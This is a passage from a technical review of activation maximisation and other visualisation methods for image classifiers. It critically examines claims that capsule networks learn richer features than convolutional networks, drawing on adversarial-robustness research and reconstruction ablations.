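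$$\frac{e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Every image gets the same probabilities and label as before, so accuracy is unchanged on any test set. But the slope of each logit changes by the slope of $g$, and a search that maximises a logit follows the new slope.

Suppose that two classes have the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. Adding $g(x) = 5x_2$ to both gives $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $-x_1 + 5x_2$. The probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$ both before and after. The images of length 1 that maximise the two logits were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and now they are (0.20, 0.98) and (−0.20, 0.98). The two images are now almost the same, and the largest value in each belongs to $x_2$, a pixel that has no effect on the decision.

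An added function can also make images more class-like. In the two-pixel example, the best classifier can have the logits $\pm(x_1 - 0.8x_2)/0.72$. Add to both of them

$$g(x) = -\frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.72}$$

and the logit for A now peaks at (0.5, 0), the average member of A, while the logit for B peaks at (−0.5, 0). The classifier makes exactly the same decisions with the same confidence, and its accuracy is still 79.8%. Its images have gone from misleading to perfect.

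Maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm avoids this, since $g$ cancels before the search begins. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues also recommends these targets, for their selectivity. But Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the slopes of the loss, $-\log p$, can also change greatly while the loss barely changes. Adding a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope for each pixel by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while every slope may change by as much as 1. They also note that these slopes are close to zero when the network is confident, so noise can easily dominate them.

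This answer is weaker than the argument about logits. The function $g$ leaves the probabilities unchanged and can push a search steadily towards any picture. A ripple changes the loss slightly, and because its height never exceeds $\epsilon$, it may disturb or trap a search but is unlikely to pull it far in one direction. Ripples are a more serious problem for saliency maps, which use the slope at a single point.

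If Punjabi and colleagues did maximise a class probability in the convolutional network, a shared $g$ cannot explain how those images look. Removing $g$ also does not make an image class-like. In the two-pixel example, maximising the probability of A with the length limited to 1 still gives (0.78, −0.62).

The proof covers softmax classifiers, and the 2017 capsule network does not apply a softmax to its class capsules. Srinivas and Fleuret do not discuss capsules, but the formula for the margin loss implies that capsule lengths, unlike logits, cannot always be shifted by the same amount without changing the loss. The loss compares the correct capsule's length with 0.9 and the other lengths with 0.1. If the correct capsule has a length of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.1, the loss is zero. Adding 0.05 to all ten lengths does not change the predicted label, but it raises the loss to 0.011. Training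 therefore discourages this shift in capsule lengths, but not in logits, where it would leave the softmax loss unchanged.

The resistance has limits. If the lengths are 0.95 and 0.03, shifting both up or down together by as much as 0.03 adds no loss, and a change that small can still have a steep slope. The loss also constrains lengths only on the training images, while an activation-maximisation search starts from noise and may never come near those images.

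### The implicit density model

If logit slopes can be anything, it is puzzling that they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from reading the logits as log-densities:

$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the ordinary softmax, so this reading is consistent with all of the classifier's outputs. When the classes are equally common, $\log p(x \mid y=i)$ equals $z_i(x)$ plus a constant. The result is a model of what each class looks like, although nobody trained it on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret call it the implicit density model.

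On this reading, adding $g$ multiplies the density of an image by $e^{g(x)}$ in every class. This changes $p(x)$, how common the image is overall, but not $p(y \mid x)$. Cross-entropy training does not constrain $p(x)$. Apart from the influence of the image prior, activation maximisation on a logit climbs to a peak of the implicit density. A class-like image is therefore evidence that this density has a peak near real members of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such images may be of limited use in understanding how the network discriminates.

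They tested their explanation by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The first version was trained normally. The second added score-matching, a penalty that makes the correct class's logit flat at the training images and curved downwards around them, so that real images sit on peaks of the implicit density. The third used anti-score-matching, which pushes the curvature the other way, up to a threshold. The fourth added only a penalty on the size of the logit's slope. They then ran gradient ascent on the logits, starting from random images, and had an independently trained classifier label the results.

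| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The most accurate network ranked third of the four for the quality of its images. The network trained with anti-score-matching was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on photographs than the one trained with score-matching, but the independent classifier recognised less than a quarter as many of its images. All four networks share an architecture, so changing the training objective is enough to make the images much better or much worse while accuracy changes only a little, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

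Srinivas and Fleuret also varied the strength of score-matching and of a term that stabilised it, which gave 20 more networks. Seven of them had accuracies between 75.3% and 76.8%, yet the independent classifier recognised anywhere from 64% of one network's images to 86% of another's. There is some connection between accuracy and recognisability over the whole set, because the two networks whose training failed, with accuracies of 9% and 34%, also produced images that were almost never recognisable. Very bad images may therefore be a sign of a broken network, but images are a poor guide to which of two networks is more accurate when both work well, as the digit networks do.

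The experiment is less clear about why the images improved. The gradient-norm penalty does not train the density, yet it gave the most recognisable images, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Smoother logits might be the common cause of the improvements. The measure of recognisability also relies on a second network instead of people. None of the images looked realistic, although those from the two networks with better scores were smoother and less noisy.

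### Confident images that nobody can recognise

If a second network gives an image the same label as the first, that is weak evidence that people could recognise what the image shows. Nguyen and colleagues evolved unrecognisable images for a digit classifier, then passed them to another network with the same design but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 46% of the images on average, and in 27% of cases both networks were more than 99% confident.

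Their main explanation also rests on the difference between $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x)$. A classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "6" can be far larger than the part that real sixes occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if nothing like it ever occurs. A model that also estimated $p(x)$ could lower its confidence for such images.

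The two-pixel classifier does the same. It gives the average member of A an 80% probability of belonging to A, and the unit-length image (0.78, −0.62) a probability of 97%. Doubling the length of that image raises the probability to 99.9%, although images like the doubled one are about 800 times rarer in class A than images like the average member. In this example, the classifier gives higher probabilities to less class-like images, even though it is the best possible classifier for these data.

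Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by retraining the digit classifier with an eleventh class for unrecognisable images. They then evolved new images against the retrained network and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images belonged to the eleventh class, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Retraining helped much more on ImageNet photographs, where a single round reduced the median confidence in evolved images from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspect that networks can distinguish evolved images from photographs more easily than from digits. One should therefore expect strange images from accurate digit classifiers.

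*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines the region as the set of all images, with any combination of pixel values, that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. The paper compares this set with the natural images that people would confidently put in the class, and describes the mismatch as exponential. On photographs that they classify correctly, ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident, whereas networks trained to resist adversarial changes reach only 60% to 70%. An activation-maximisation search with the same confidence threshold can therefore stop at a level that is typical for photographs in one network but well above typical in another.

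### Predictive features that people cannot see

An image that looks like noise might still show features that help the network classify correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has changed each image slightly, and non-robust if the adversary can destroy or reverse the correlation.

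To find out how much non-robust features contribute, they took the training photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and changed each one almost invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so the labels would look wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

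In that version the new labels were random, and faint traces of visible features may have helped a little. In a stricter version, every photograph of one class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would give the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so patterns that people cannot see can have considerable discriminative power. Ilyas and colleagues add that image priors which make explanations readable can hide predictive features that the model uses. A median filter that removes grain from a digit image might hide such features.

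Robust networks do give clearer images. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several teams who found this in activation maximisation and saliency maps after adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss. Ilyas and colleagues explain it with a model of two classes whose members follow bell curves, like the two pixels. In this model, robust training blends the classifier's learned covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which describes pixels that vary independently. The classifier then relies less on cancelling shared noise, and its gradient turns towards the difference between the class means.

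In a simplified version of this for the two pixels, adding the identity matrix to the noise covariance changes the best weights from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4). The table also gives each classifier's accuracy after an adversary moves every image a distance of 0.4 in the most harmful direction.

| Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Image at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8) | 79.8% | 49.2% | (0.78, −0.62) |
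| (1, −0.4) | 75.6% | 53.8% | (0.93, −0.37) |
| (1, 0) | 69.1% | 54.0% | (1, 0) |

The images become more class-like as accuracy falls and robustness rises, so for these classifiers, a class-like image is better evidence of robustness than of accuracy. The trade-off between the two is not inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust.

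Later work has qualified the account of non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with robust ones and may be more interpretable than their noisy appearance suggests. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial images use no predictive features and instead exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. Noise in an activation-maximisation image could likewise be a useful feature or a quirk of one training run, and a reader cannot tell which from the image alone.

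Other recent studies look for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The evidence is strongest in small artificial models, where changing the superposition changed the robustness. In real models, the experiments only changed the robustness and measured the effect on superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent. On synthetic data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If this also holds for photographs, a robust network's images are clearer partly because it has fewer features, which is nearly the opposite of what Punjabi and colleagues inferred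 when they took clear images as a sign of richer features.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a paper on attacks that recover faces from a classifier, cites a 2023 result that links clear gradients to a particular kind of robustness. Gradients look meaningful to people when they point along the directions in which task-relevant parts of real images vary. For the best possible classifier, having such gradients is equivalent to ignoring changes that lead away from those directions.

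*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, on the grounds that its gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. This is plausible for the ripple in the loss, since an attack during training would exploit steep slopes, but it does not hold for the same function added to every logit. That function cancels in the probabilities of altered and original images alike, so adversarial training with cross-entropy cannot penalise it. A robust network's logit images may be clear in practice, but its training loss does not guarantee this.

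### Whether steep slopes mark the pixels that matter

Activation maximisation follows the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels, so it matters whether the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes are also the discriminative ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests this by keeping either the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes in each image or those with the smallest, blanking the rest and training a new network on the result. The new network's accuracy measures how much information about the class the kept pixels contain.

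For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the pixels with the steepest slopes gave lower accuracy than those with the shallowest when less than 40% of the image was kept. Simpler networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing their slopes did no better than a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks did considerably better, and their advantage grew with the size of the changes they had trained against.

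Photographs don't come with labels showing which pixels determine their class, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where those pixels are known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other is a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their answers. Yet their slopes with respect to the input pixels were large on the patch as well as the digit. Robust networks were equally accurate, but their slopes were large only on the digit.

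Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage, where the slopes mark the patch as well as the digit because the digit sits in the patch's position in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' slopes marked only the digit. They also proved for a simplified dataset that an ideal classifier with one hidden layer can have equally large slopes at every position where a signal might occur, including positions where the given image has none.

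Activation maximisation works without an input image, so it would probably combine these positions. For class "0", running it on an ordinary BlockMNIST network could well produce an image with parts of a zero in both blocks. No image in the dataset has this pattern, yet the network misclassifies only about one in 10,000 test images.

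## The experiment that compared capsule and convolutional features

Error rates on MNIST could hardly show whether capsule networks work differently from convolutional ones. Over five training runs of each, Punjabi and colleagues' capsule network had an average error rate of 0.28% and their convolutional baseline 0.49%, or 28 and 49 errors on the 10,000 test digits. They used activation maximisation to compare the features instead. Few researchers had tried it on capsules, though Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, mention that Afshar, Plataniotis and Mohammadi applied it in 2019 to a capsule network that classified brain tumours.

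### The images of a "6" and a "1"

Punjabi and colleagues ran the search 100 times for each network and digit, using the pixel clipping and median filter. They arranged each set of 100 images in a ten-by-ten grid, from the highest activation at the top left to the lowest at the bottom right, so a reader can see the failures as well as the successes. The images in a grid appear to come from a single trained network, so they show how much the results vary between searches but not between training runs.

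The paper shows grids of images for "6" and "1" and reports similar results for the other digits. All 100 capsule images of "6" have a closed loop at the bottom and a tail that curves upwards. The convolutional images of "6" have vague oblong shapes in the lower half, which probably correspond to the loop, and no clear tail. The capsule images of "1" look handwritten but have a few more artefacts than those of "6", for instance in the last row, where the activations are lowest. The convolutional images of "1" are mostly vertical lines.

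### The argument about feature complexity

From these grids, the paper argues as follows:

1. A class image combines the features that the network uses to represent the class.
2. The capsule images of "6" show the loop and the tail, so the capsule network uses both to classify.
3. The convolutional images show little more than a loop, so the convolutional network looks only for a loop.
4. Both networks classify more than 99% of the test digits correctly, so classification power alone cannot explain the difference.
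5. The capsule network's features are therefore more complex and capture more of the class.

Some people write a "1" as a bare stroke, and others add a flag at the top or a line underneath. Punjabi and colleagues also conclude from the images of "1" that capsules encode more of this variation within a class than convolutional features do.

Both networks learned from the same digits, and both searches used the same filter and clipping. The tail appears in all 100 images from the capsule network and in hardly any from the baseline, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. A plausible explanation is that few digits other than "6" have a single small loop low in the frame, so once a network detects that loop, the tail adds little to classification. The paper cites earlier work to support the view that convolutional networks tend to settle on the simplest feature that separates the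 classes. The capsule network also has to supply its decoder with enough information to redraw the tail. The most defensible claim is that the "6" capsule responds to more of the digit than the baseline's "6" output does, whether or not the extra part helps to classify it.

Even this version depends on judging by eye. The paper does not define feature complexity or measure it in the images, and nobody counted how many of the convolutional sixes have a trace of a tail.

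### Capsule images without a filter

Capsules do not always give clear images. In *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018) searched without an image prior for inputs that activate class capsules. They started from 60 random images and took 1,000 steps from each towards a capsule length of 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 per step. They then averaged the five best results. They used the 2017 network design with an extra layer of 32 capsules, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes.

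The search brought each of this network's ten class capsules to a length of 0.99 with only "separate lonely pixels", yet a network of the same kind classified 90.1% of the clothing correctly. Vectors and dynamic routing are therefore not enough to produce readable images. The data and the extra layer may explain some of the contrast with the clean sixes of 2020, but so may the median filter, which erases isolated dots. The filter was the same for both networks in 2020, so it cannot explain the difference between them by itself, though it may have made the capsule images look cleaner.

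Peer and colleagues wanted capsules that respond only to features people can recognise, which they called γ-capsules. They changed the routing so that each lower capsule contributes mainly to one higher capsule, and they trained the network on adversarial examples. Most of the network's class images then resembled clothing, with capsule lengths between 0.59 and 0.93. Since adversarial training also makes images clearer in convolutional networks, the new routing may be only partly responsible for this result.

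A class image can be a poor guide to what a network recognises, as two classes of this network show. After 5,000 training steps, the images for "shirt" and "sneaker" were both unreadable, yet the network correctly labelled 760 of 989 sneakers and none of 997 shirts. Peer and colleagues concluded that "sneaker" had become a none-of-the-above class, which arbitrary inputs activate. Given one of these unreadable images, the reconstruction network drew a sneaker. A reader who took the sneaker image as a summary of the features used for sneakers would have wrongly expected the network to fail on them too.

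### Features missing from an image

A network can also rely on a feature that the search leaves almost undrawn. Let $L$ and $T$ be how much of the loop and the tail an image contains, each from 0 to 1, and suppose that the probability of "6" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10L + 2T - 3)}}$$

Gradient ascent on $p$, starting from an empty image, makes the loop grow five times as fast as the tail. When the loop is complete, $T$ is only 0.2, but $p$ is already 0.9994. The slopes are then about 400 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, so the tail barely grows after that. The finished image has a loop and only a faint smudge for a tail, which a filter might remove. Yet the tail determines how difficult cases are classified. A badly written six with $L = 0.3$ has a probability of 0.50 without a tail and 0.88 with a full one.

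The example assumes that the search maximises a probability, as the paper's description of the convolutional target suggests. Capsule lengths saturate too, so a feature missing from a capsule image may still be present in the network.

Some features are the absence of a stroke. An "8" has a second loop where a "6" has a gap on the right, so a network could tell them apart by checking whether that area is empty. In the image, this feature would appear only as a dark area, which is easy to overlook.

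A network may not need every feature in its image to classify a digit correctly. In *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) silenced all but 35 of the 256 filters in the first layer and all but 10 units in the primary capsule layer of a trained capsule network of the 2017 design. The network still classified 95.1% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% when intact, though another way of choosing the units gave 78.5%. The decoder's reconstructions from these few units were incomplete, but the remaining strokes seemed sufficient to characterise each digit. A tail in the capsule image therefore suggests that the tail lengthens the "6" capsule's output vector, but not that the network would misclassify ordinary sixes without it.

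### Variation within a class

A single image that maximises one output reveals little about variation. For example, a "1" with a flag and a base line shows only one way of writing the digit. Variation could appear across the 100 runs if some produced a bare stroke and others a flagged one, but Punjabi and colleagues do not report how many kinds of "1" the grid contains. They mention, but did not use, a method that shows different facets of a class through clustering. Averaging the images would also have been a simple check for variation. Peer and colleagues averaged their five best images, partly because the average looks blurred if a capsule responds to several different things.

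The convolutional network could still cope with variation in how a 1 is written, even though its images for that digit are plain vertical lines. Bare, flagged and underlined 1s all contain an upright stroke, so a unit that responds only to that stroke could recognise all of them, and its class image would be a plain line.

### What nearly equal accuracy leaves open

With error rates of 0.28% and 0.49%, the two networks must give the same correct label to at least 9,923 of the 10,000 test digits, so their labels can differ on at most 77. They could still reach the same labels in different ways. A network that uses only the loop could do almost as well as one that uses the loop and the tail, so the argument about feature complexity is consistent with these error rates.

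The γ-capsule experiments show that networks with similar test accuracy can differ greatly under adversarial attack. With normal training, the network with the old routing classified 99.12% of MNIST correctly and the γ-capsule network 98.91%. Peer and colleagues then let an adversary change each pixel by up to 0.3. The accuracy of the network with the old routing fell to 0.25%, while the γ-capsule network, after training on such attacks, scored 92.40%. The γ-capsule network also scored 97.10% under a weaker attack, so its accuracy on unaltered digits cannot have been much lower than the other network's.

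The two networks also differed slightly in accuracy in 2020. The baseline made 75% more errors than the capsule network, and the gap of 0.21 percentage points is large compared with the reported spreads of 0.017 and 0.027. Punjabi and colleagues set this gap aside when they attribute the images to feature complexity, yet they treat a smaller gap, of 0.11 points, as consistent with the noisier images from the capsule network without reconstruction. They propose repeating the comparison on harder data but concede that a larger difference in accuracy would make the features more difficult to compare.

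### Changing a digit through its capsule vector

The transformation analysis examines what the direction of a capsule vector encodes. The class images do not show this because they were made by maximising only the vector's length. The analysis starts with one handwritten digit and a series of altered copies, for example a "7" enlarged and shrunk by up to 40%, or a digit rotated by up to 45° either way. The network turns each copy into a class capsule vector of 16 numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. The copies form a curve when plotted on these two components.

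Punjabi and colleagues then moved the original digit's vector along the second component and used activation matching to turn the altered vectors into images. If the component encodes size, these images should show the "7" growing and shrinking.

Changes in scale came out well, with slight distortions, as did vertical shifts and changes in stroke thickness. Rotation came out poorly. In one direction only the tail of a "2" turned, and in the other mainly its top. The paper's explanation is that MNIST contains few strongly rotated digits, so training did little to make the network encode large rotations. This is plausible, and it suggests that the vectors encode the variation in the training data, not transformations in general.

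Moving along the first component made the digits lose their shape. Punjabi and colleagues suggest that this component may reflect the capsule's length, and with it the identity of the class. A later study by Mitterreiter and colleagues offers some support. They found that capsule lengths in the hidden layers of their networks changed more as they distorted the input more strongly, although ideally only the direction would change. However, Punjabi and colleagues place an unrotated digit at about −2 on the first component, which complicates their suggestion. Capsule vectors are shorter than 1, so none can lie that far from their average, and the numbers were presumably rescaled before the analysis. After rescaling, the direction of greatest variation, which is the first component, need not be the one that changes the length most.

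These results are better evidence than the images of "1" about variation within a class, because they link measured changes in a digit to changes in its vector. Unlike the 2017 experiment, they don't rely on the decoder, though some of the matched images' clarity comes from the real digit used to produce them.

The analysis does not include a convolutional network. Any network whose outputs change gradually with its input will turn a slowly growing "7" into a fairly smooth curve, so the 192 units before the baseline's last layer might have done the same. The matching step would also work on them. Bondarenko and colleagues describe a 2019 study that made this kind of comparison for shifted images. Lin, Li and Ma moved images in two directions and reduced the middle-layer outputs of a capsule and a convolutional network to two-dimensional maps. The capsule network's map followed the grid of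 shifts much better. This result favours capsules, but only for shifts. It also does not establish Punjabi and colleagues' further claim that such encoding can help classification, which would require measuring its effect on errors.

The numbers in the vector also do not each have their own meaning. Tawalbeh and Oramas measured capsule dimensions on MNIST and found values from −0.55 to 0.5, a range about twice as wide as the one tried in 2017. Over this range, changing a single dimension often altered rotation and thickness together, and the same dimension could control different properties in different digits. This fits the 2020 analysis, in which changing the scale required adjusting several of the 16 numbers at once.

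### Whether capsules encode parts and wholes

A single class capsule could respond to both the loop and the tail of a "6" without any lower capsule that represents either one. An image with both strokes therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the network assembled the digit from parts, as capsules were meant to do. Later studies looked for such parts inside the networks.

Tawalbeh and Oramas made one heat map of the pixels that affect a primary capsule and another of those that affect the class capsule. They then measured how much of the first fell inside the strong region of the second, as it should if the primary capsule represents part of the digit. On MNIST, the overlap was 31%, 12% and 3% when the threshold for a strong pixel was 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. They took the low scores as a sign that capsules may not encode parts and wholes, but acknowledged that the measure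 gives higher scores to smooth heat maps and theirs were sparse. The score is weak evidence either way because it changes tenfold with the threshold. They also did not score convolutional networks for comparison.

The routing gives stronger reasons for doubt. Peer and colleagues measured how selectively lower capsules contribute to higher ones with

$$T = 1 - \frac{H}{\log J}$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the coupling coefficients and $J$ is the number of higher capsules. The score is 1 if every lower capsule contributes to just one higher capsule, and 0 if each spreads its contribution evenly. Dynamic routing scored 0.02 on MNIST. With ten higher capsules, a lower capsule has this score if it gives 20% of its contribution to one of them and about 9% to each of the others. The hidden capsules in this network also varied in length almost as much across images of zeros alone as across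 all ten digits, so their lengths depended little on which digit was present.

Mitterreiter and colleagues found something similar in the primary capsules, which were active for every image, even though a capsule that represents a digit's tail should be inactive when the digit has none. Sabour also writes in her thesis that capsule networks are still limited because they cannot learn effective low-level descriptions of parts.

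Bondarenko and colleagues studied matrix capsules, a 2018 design in which a 4 × 4 matrix describes how something appears and a separate number, the activation, indicates its presence. The class capsules did contain information about parts. Changing one element of the matrix bent the top line of a "7", another lengthened the bottom curve of a "5", and a third opened or closed the top of a "4". In the hidden layers, however, each capsule type had nearly the same average activation for all ten digits, so none appeared specific to particular digits. Averages can hide differences in position, and the matrices may carry information that the activations lack. Still, the evidence better fits a class capsule that records the shape of local strokes than a hierarchy with a separate capsule for each stroke.

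### Capsule visualisation in 2025 and 2026

*Interpreting capsule networks for image classification by routing path visualization* (Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues, 2026), a reprinted abstract of a 2025 journal article, describes a way to display how much of each region of a real image the network routes to each capsule. The maps could locate the predicted object precisely, although the network had learned only from class labels. They are more direct evidence about routing than a class image, because they use the couplings for a particular input.

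*A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*, a survey of the field, distinguishes interpreting a model from explaining its predictions, and finds that capsule research has mostly neglected explanation. The 2020 argument moves from interpretation to explanation when it goes from describing what the "6" capsule has learned to claiming which features the network uses to classify a six.

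*Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from heat maps of photographs. It uses Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by the gradient of a class score to mark the regions behind a prediction. The capsule network's maps covered the whole fruit, while those of DenseNet, a convolutional network, marked only the edges or included parts of the background. The paper describes the wider coverage as what dynamic routing predicts. But it also credits the capsule network's dilated convolutions, whose spaced-out kernels cover a larger area, and a comparison with DenseNet cannot separate the two effects.

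## What changes when the reconstruction network is removed or added

The capsule and convolutional networks of 2020 differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from their images alone which difference matters. Punjabi and colleagues also ran an ablation, a narrower comparison in which they trained the same capsule network without its reconstruction network, the decoder that redraws the input during training. They removed it by setting its part of the loss to zero. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent change in the images must come from the missing component.

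Without the reconstruction network, the images of a "6" became much harder to read. Features of the digit may still be present, but a lot of noise covers them. Punjabi and colleagues found this natural, because a decoder trains the network to turn its features back into an image. They also noted that the network without reconstruction made more errors, and concluded that its features "did not have as much discriminative power". These claims are separate, because the images could have become noisier for the reason they give even if the number of errors had stayed the same.

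### Errors per 10,000 digits

Punjabi and colleagues trained each version of the capsule network five times. They switched dynamic routing on or off and gave reconstruction a weight of zero, a weak weight, or a strong weight 20 times the weak one. Without routing, the network keeps its capsules but no longer adjusts the coupling coefficients for each image. The average numbers of errors on the 10,000 test images were:

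| Network | No reconstruction | Weak reconstruction | Strong reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules with routing | 39 | 31 | 28 |
| Capsules without routing | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Convolutional baseline | 49 | not trained | not trained |

With routing, removing strong reconstruction leads to 11 more misclassified images. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the reported spread between training runs is about two images for each of these versions. The difference is more than nine times its standard error if the spreads are standard deviations, and about four times if they are standard errors. Without routing, removing strong reconstruction adds one misclassified image, which is well within the spread. Removing it therefore causes a small but real loss of discriminative power with routing, and almost none without it.

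The networks without routing would have been the better test of the conclusion, but Punjabi and colleagues do not report class images for them. These networks' accuracy hardly depends on reconstruction, so if noise in the images reflects lost discriminative power, removing the decoder should leave their images about as clear as before. If the noise instead appears because the network no longer has to reconstruct its input, their images should become noisy too.

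The ablated network with routing also makes ten fewer errors than the convolutional baseline, so it separates the digits better even though its images are noisy. Punjabi and colleagues assumed that the 21-error difference between the two architectures is too small to explain why their images look different. If so, the 11-error difference between the full and ablated capsule networks is also too small to explain why theirs do.

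Part of the 11-image loss may come from routing. Without reconstruction, the network makes 39 errors with routing and 34 without it, and Punjabi and colleagues acknowledge that routing alone may hinder classification. Removing routing as well as the decoder recovers about half of the loss, which suggests that the features had not lost much discriminative power.

### Other ablations of the decoder

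Sabour and colleagues had run a similar ablation in 2017, with three training runs per version. With three rounds of routing, reconstruction lowered the error rate from 0.35% to 0.25%, a difference of ten images. With one round, it lowered the rate from 0.34% to 0.29%, a difference of five. In the first round every coupling coefficient has its starting value of one tenth, so a network with one round should be equivalent to the 2020 network without routing. Both studies therefore found that reconstruction helps more when the network also uses routing, but they disagree about how much it helps without routing.

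The two studies' results differ more for the baseline. Sabour and colleagues reported 39 errors for their convolutional network, and Punjabi and colleagues got 49 from the same specification. Training the network again in another laboratory changed the result by about as much as removing the decoder did. The 2020 capsule network without reconstruction also made as many errors as the 2017 baseline. Differences this small are informative only within one study, where the same people trained every network the same way.

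Capsules clearly do not need a reconstruction network to tell digits apart. In *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020) used a simpler kind of capsule, which has no routing and multiplies vectors element by element instead of by a matrix. In a comparison with ten runs per version, adding a reconstruction network made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The version without one averaged about 23 errors, slightly fewer than the best capsule network of Sabour and colleagues (2017), though Byerly and colleagues distorted their training digits in more ways, which probably helped. These comparisons depend on very few digits. In a separate set of 96 networks with the simpler capsules, all 96 gave the same answer on 9,912 of the test digits, so every difference in accuracy among them came from the other 88.

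Yang, Li and Yu (2021), in *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules*, used the disputed term in a narrower sense. They wanted the correct class capsule to be long and the others short, and replaced dynamic routing with coefficients trained directly for this purpose. They tested two variants with and without reconstruction, which gives four comparisons:

| Data and variant | Errors with reconstruction | Errors without reconstruction |
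|---|---|---|
| Digits, $l_2$ variant | 35 | 35 |
| Digits, $l_1$ variant | 32 | 44 |
| Clothing, $l_2$ variant | 701 | 675 |
| Clothing, $l_1$ variant | 676 | 677 |

Removing the decoder made one variant worse on digits and the other better on clothing. Yang and colleagues don't report the spread of their results, and they trained the digit networks without reconstruction on smaller batches of images, so the 12 extra errors may have another cause. Still, if the decoder were essential to discriminative power, removing it should have had a more consistent effect.

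Reconstruction can matter more on harder data. In *VideoCapsuleNet* (2018), a capsule network for recognising actions in video, reconstruction improved performance by about 10% when the network was trained only on class labels. When the network was also trained to locate the action in each frame, adding reconstruction lowered its accuracy. Reconstructing the video probably helps the network find the relevant parts, but interferes once the network is trained to find them more directly.

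### Why redrawing makes the images more class-like

The decoder needs more than a class capsule's length, because the capsule's 16 numbers have to determine every stroke of the digit. If the tail of a "6" gets longer, at least one of these numbers must change, or the decoder will draw the old tail. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) write that the gradients from the decoder force the capsule to capture a lot of information about the image. The margin loss does not do this, because it is zero for the correct capsule with any vector of length at least 0.9.

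Activation maximisation follows the slope of the capsule's length, which depends on all 16 numbers. For pixel $p$ it is

$$\frac{\partial \|\mathbf{v}\|}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d=1}^{16} \frac{v_d}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\,\frac{\partial v_d}{\partial x_p}$$

The search follows a weighted sum of the slopes of the capsule's individual numbers. If one number tracks the size of the loop and another the length of the tail, the pixels that affect them lie along those strokes, so the weighted sum traces strokes too. If the numbers also respond to single-pixel grain, the sum includes that grain and the search adds it to the image.

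It is less obvious why redrawing should make the numbers respond to strokes and not to grain. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, worked out the answer for a linear network, whose best weights one can calculate exactly. An encoder reduces each image to $K$ numbers, and a classifier and a decoder both work from these:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|W^\top V^\top X - Y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\|^2$$

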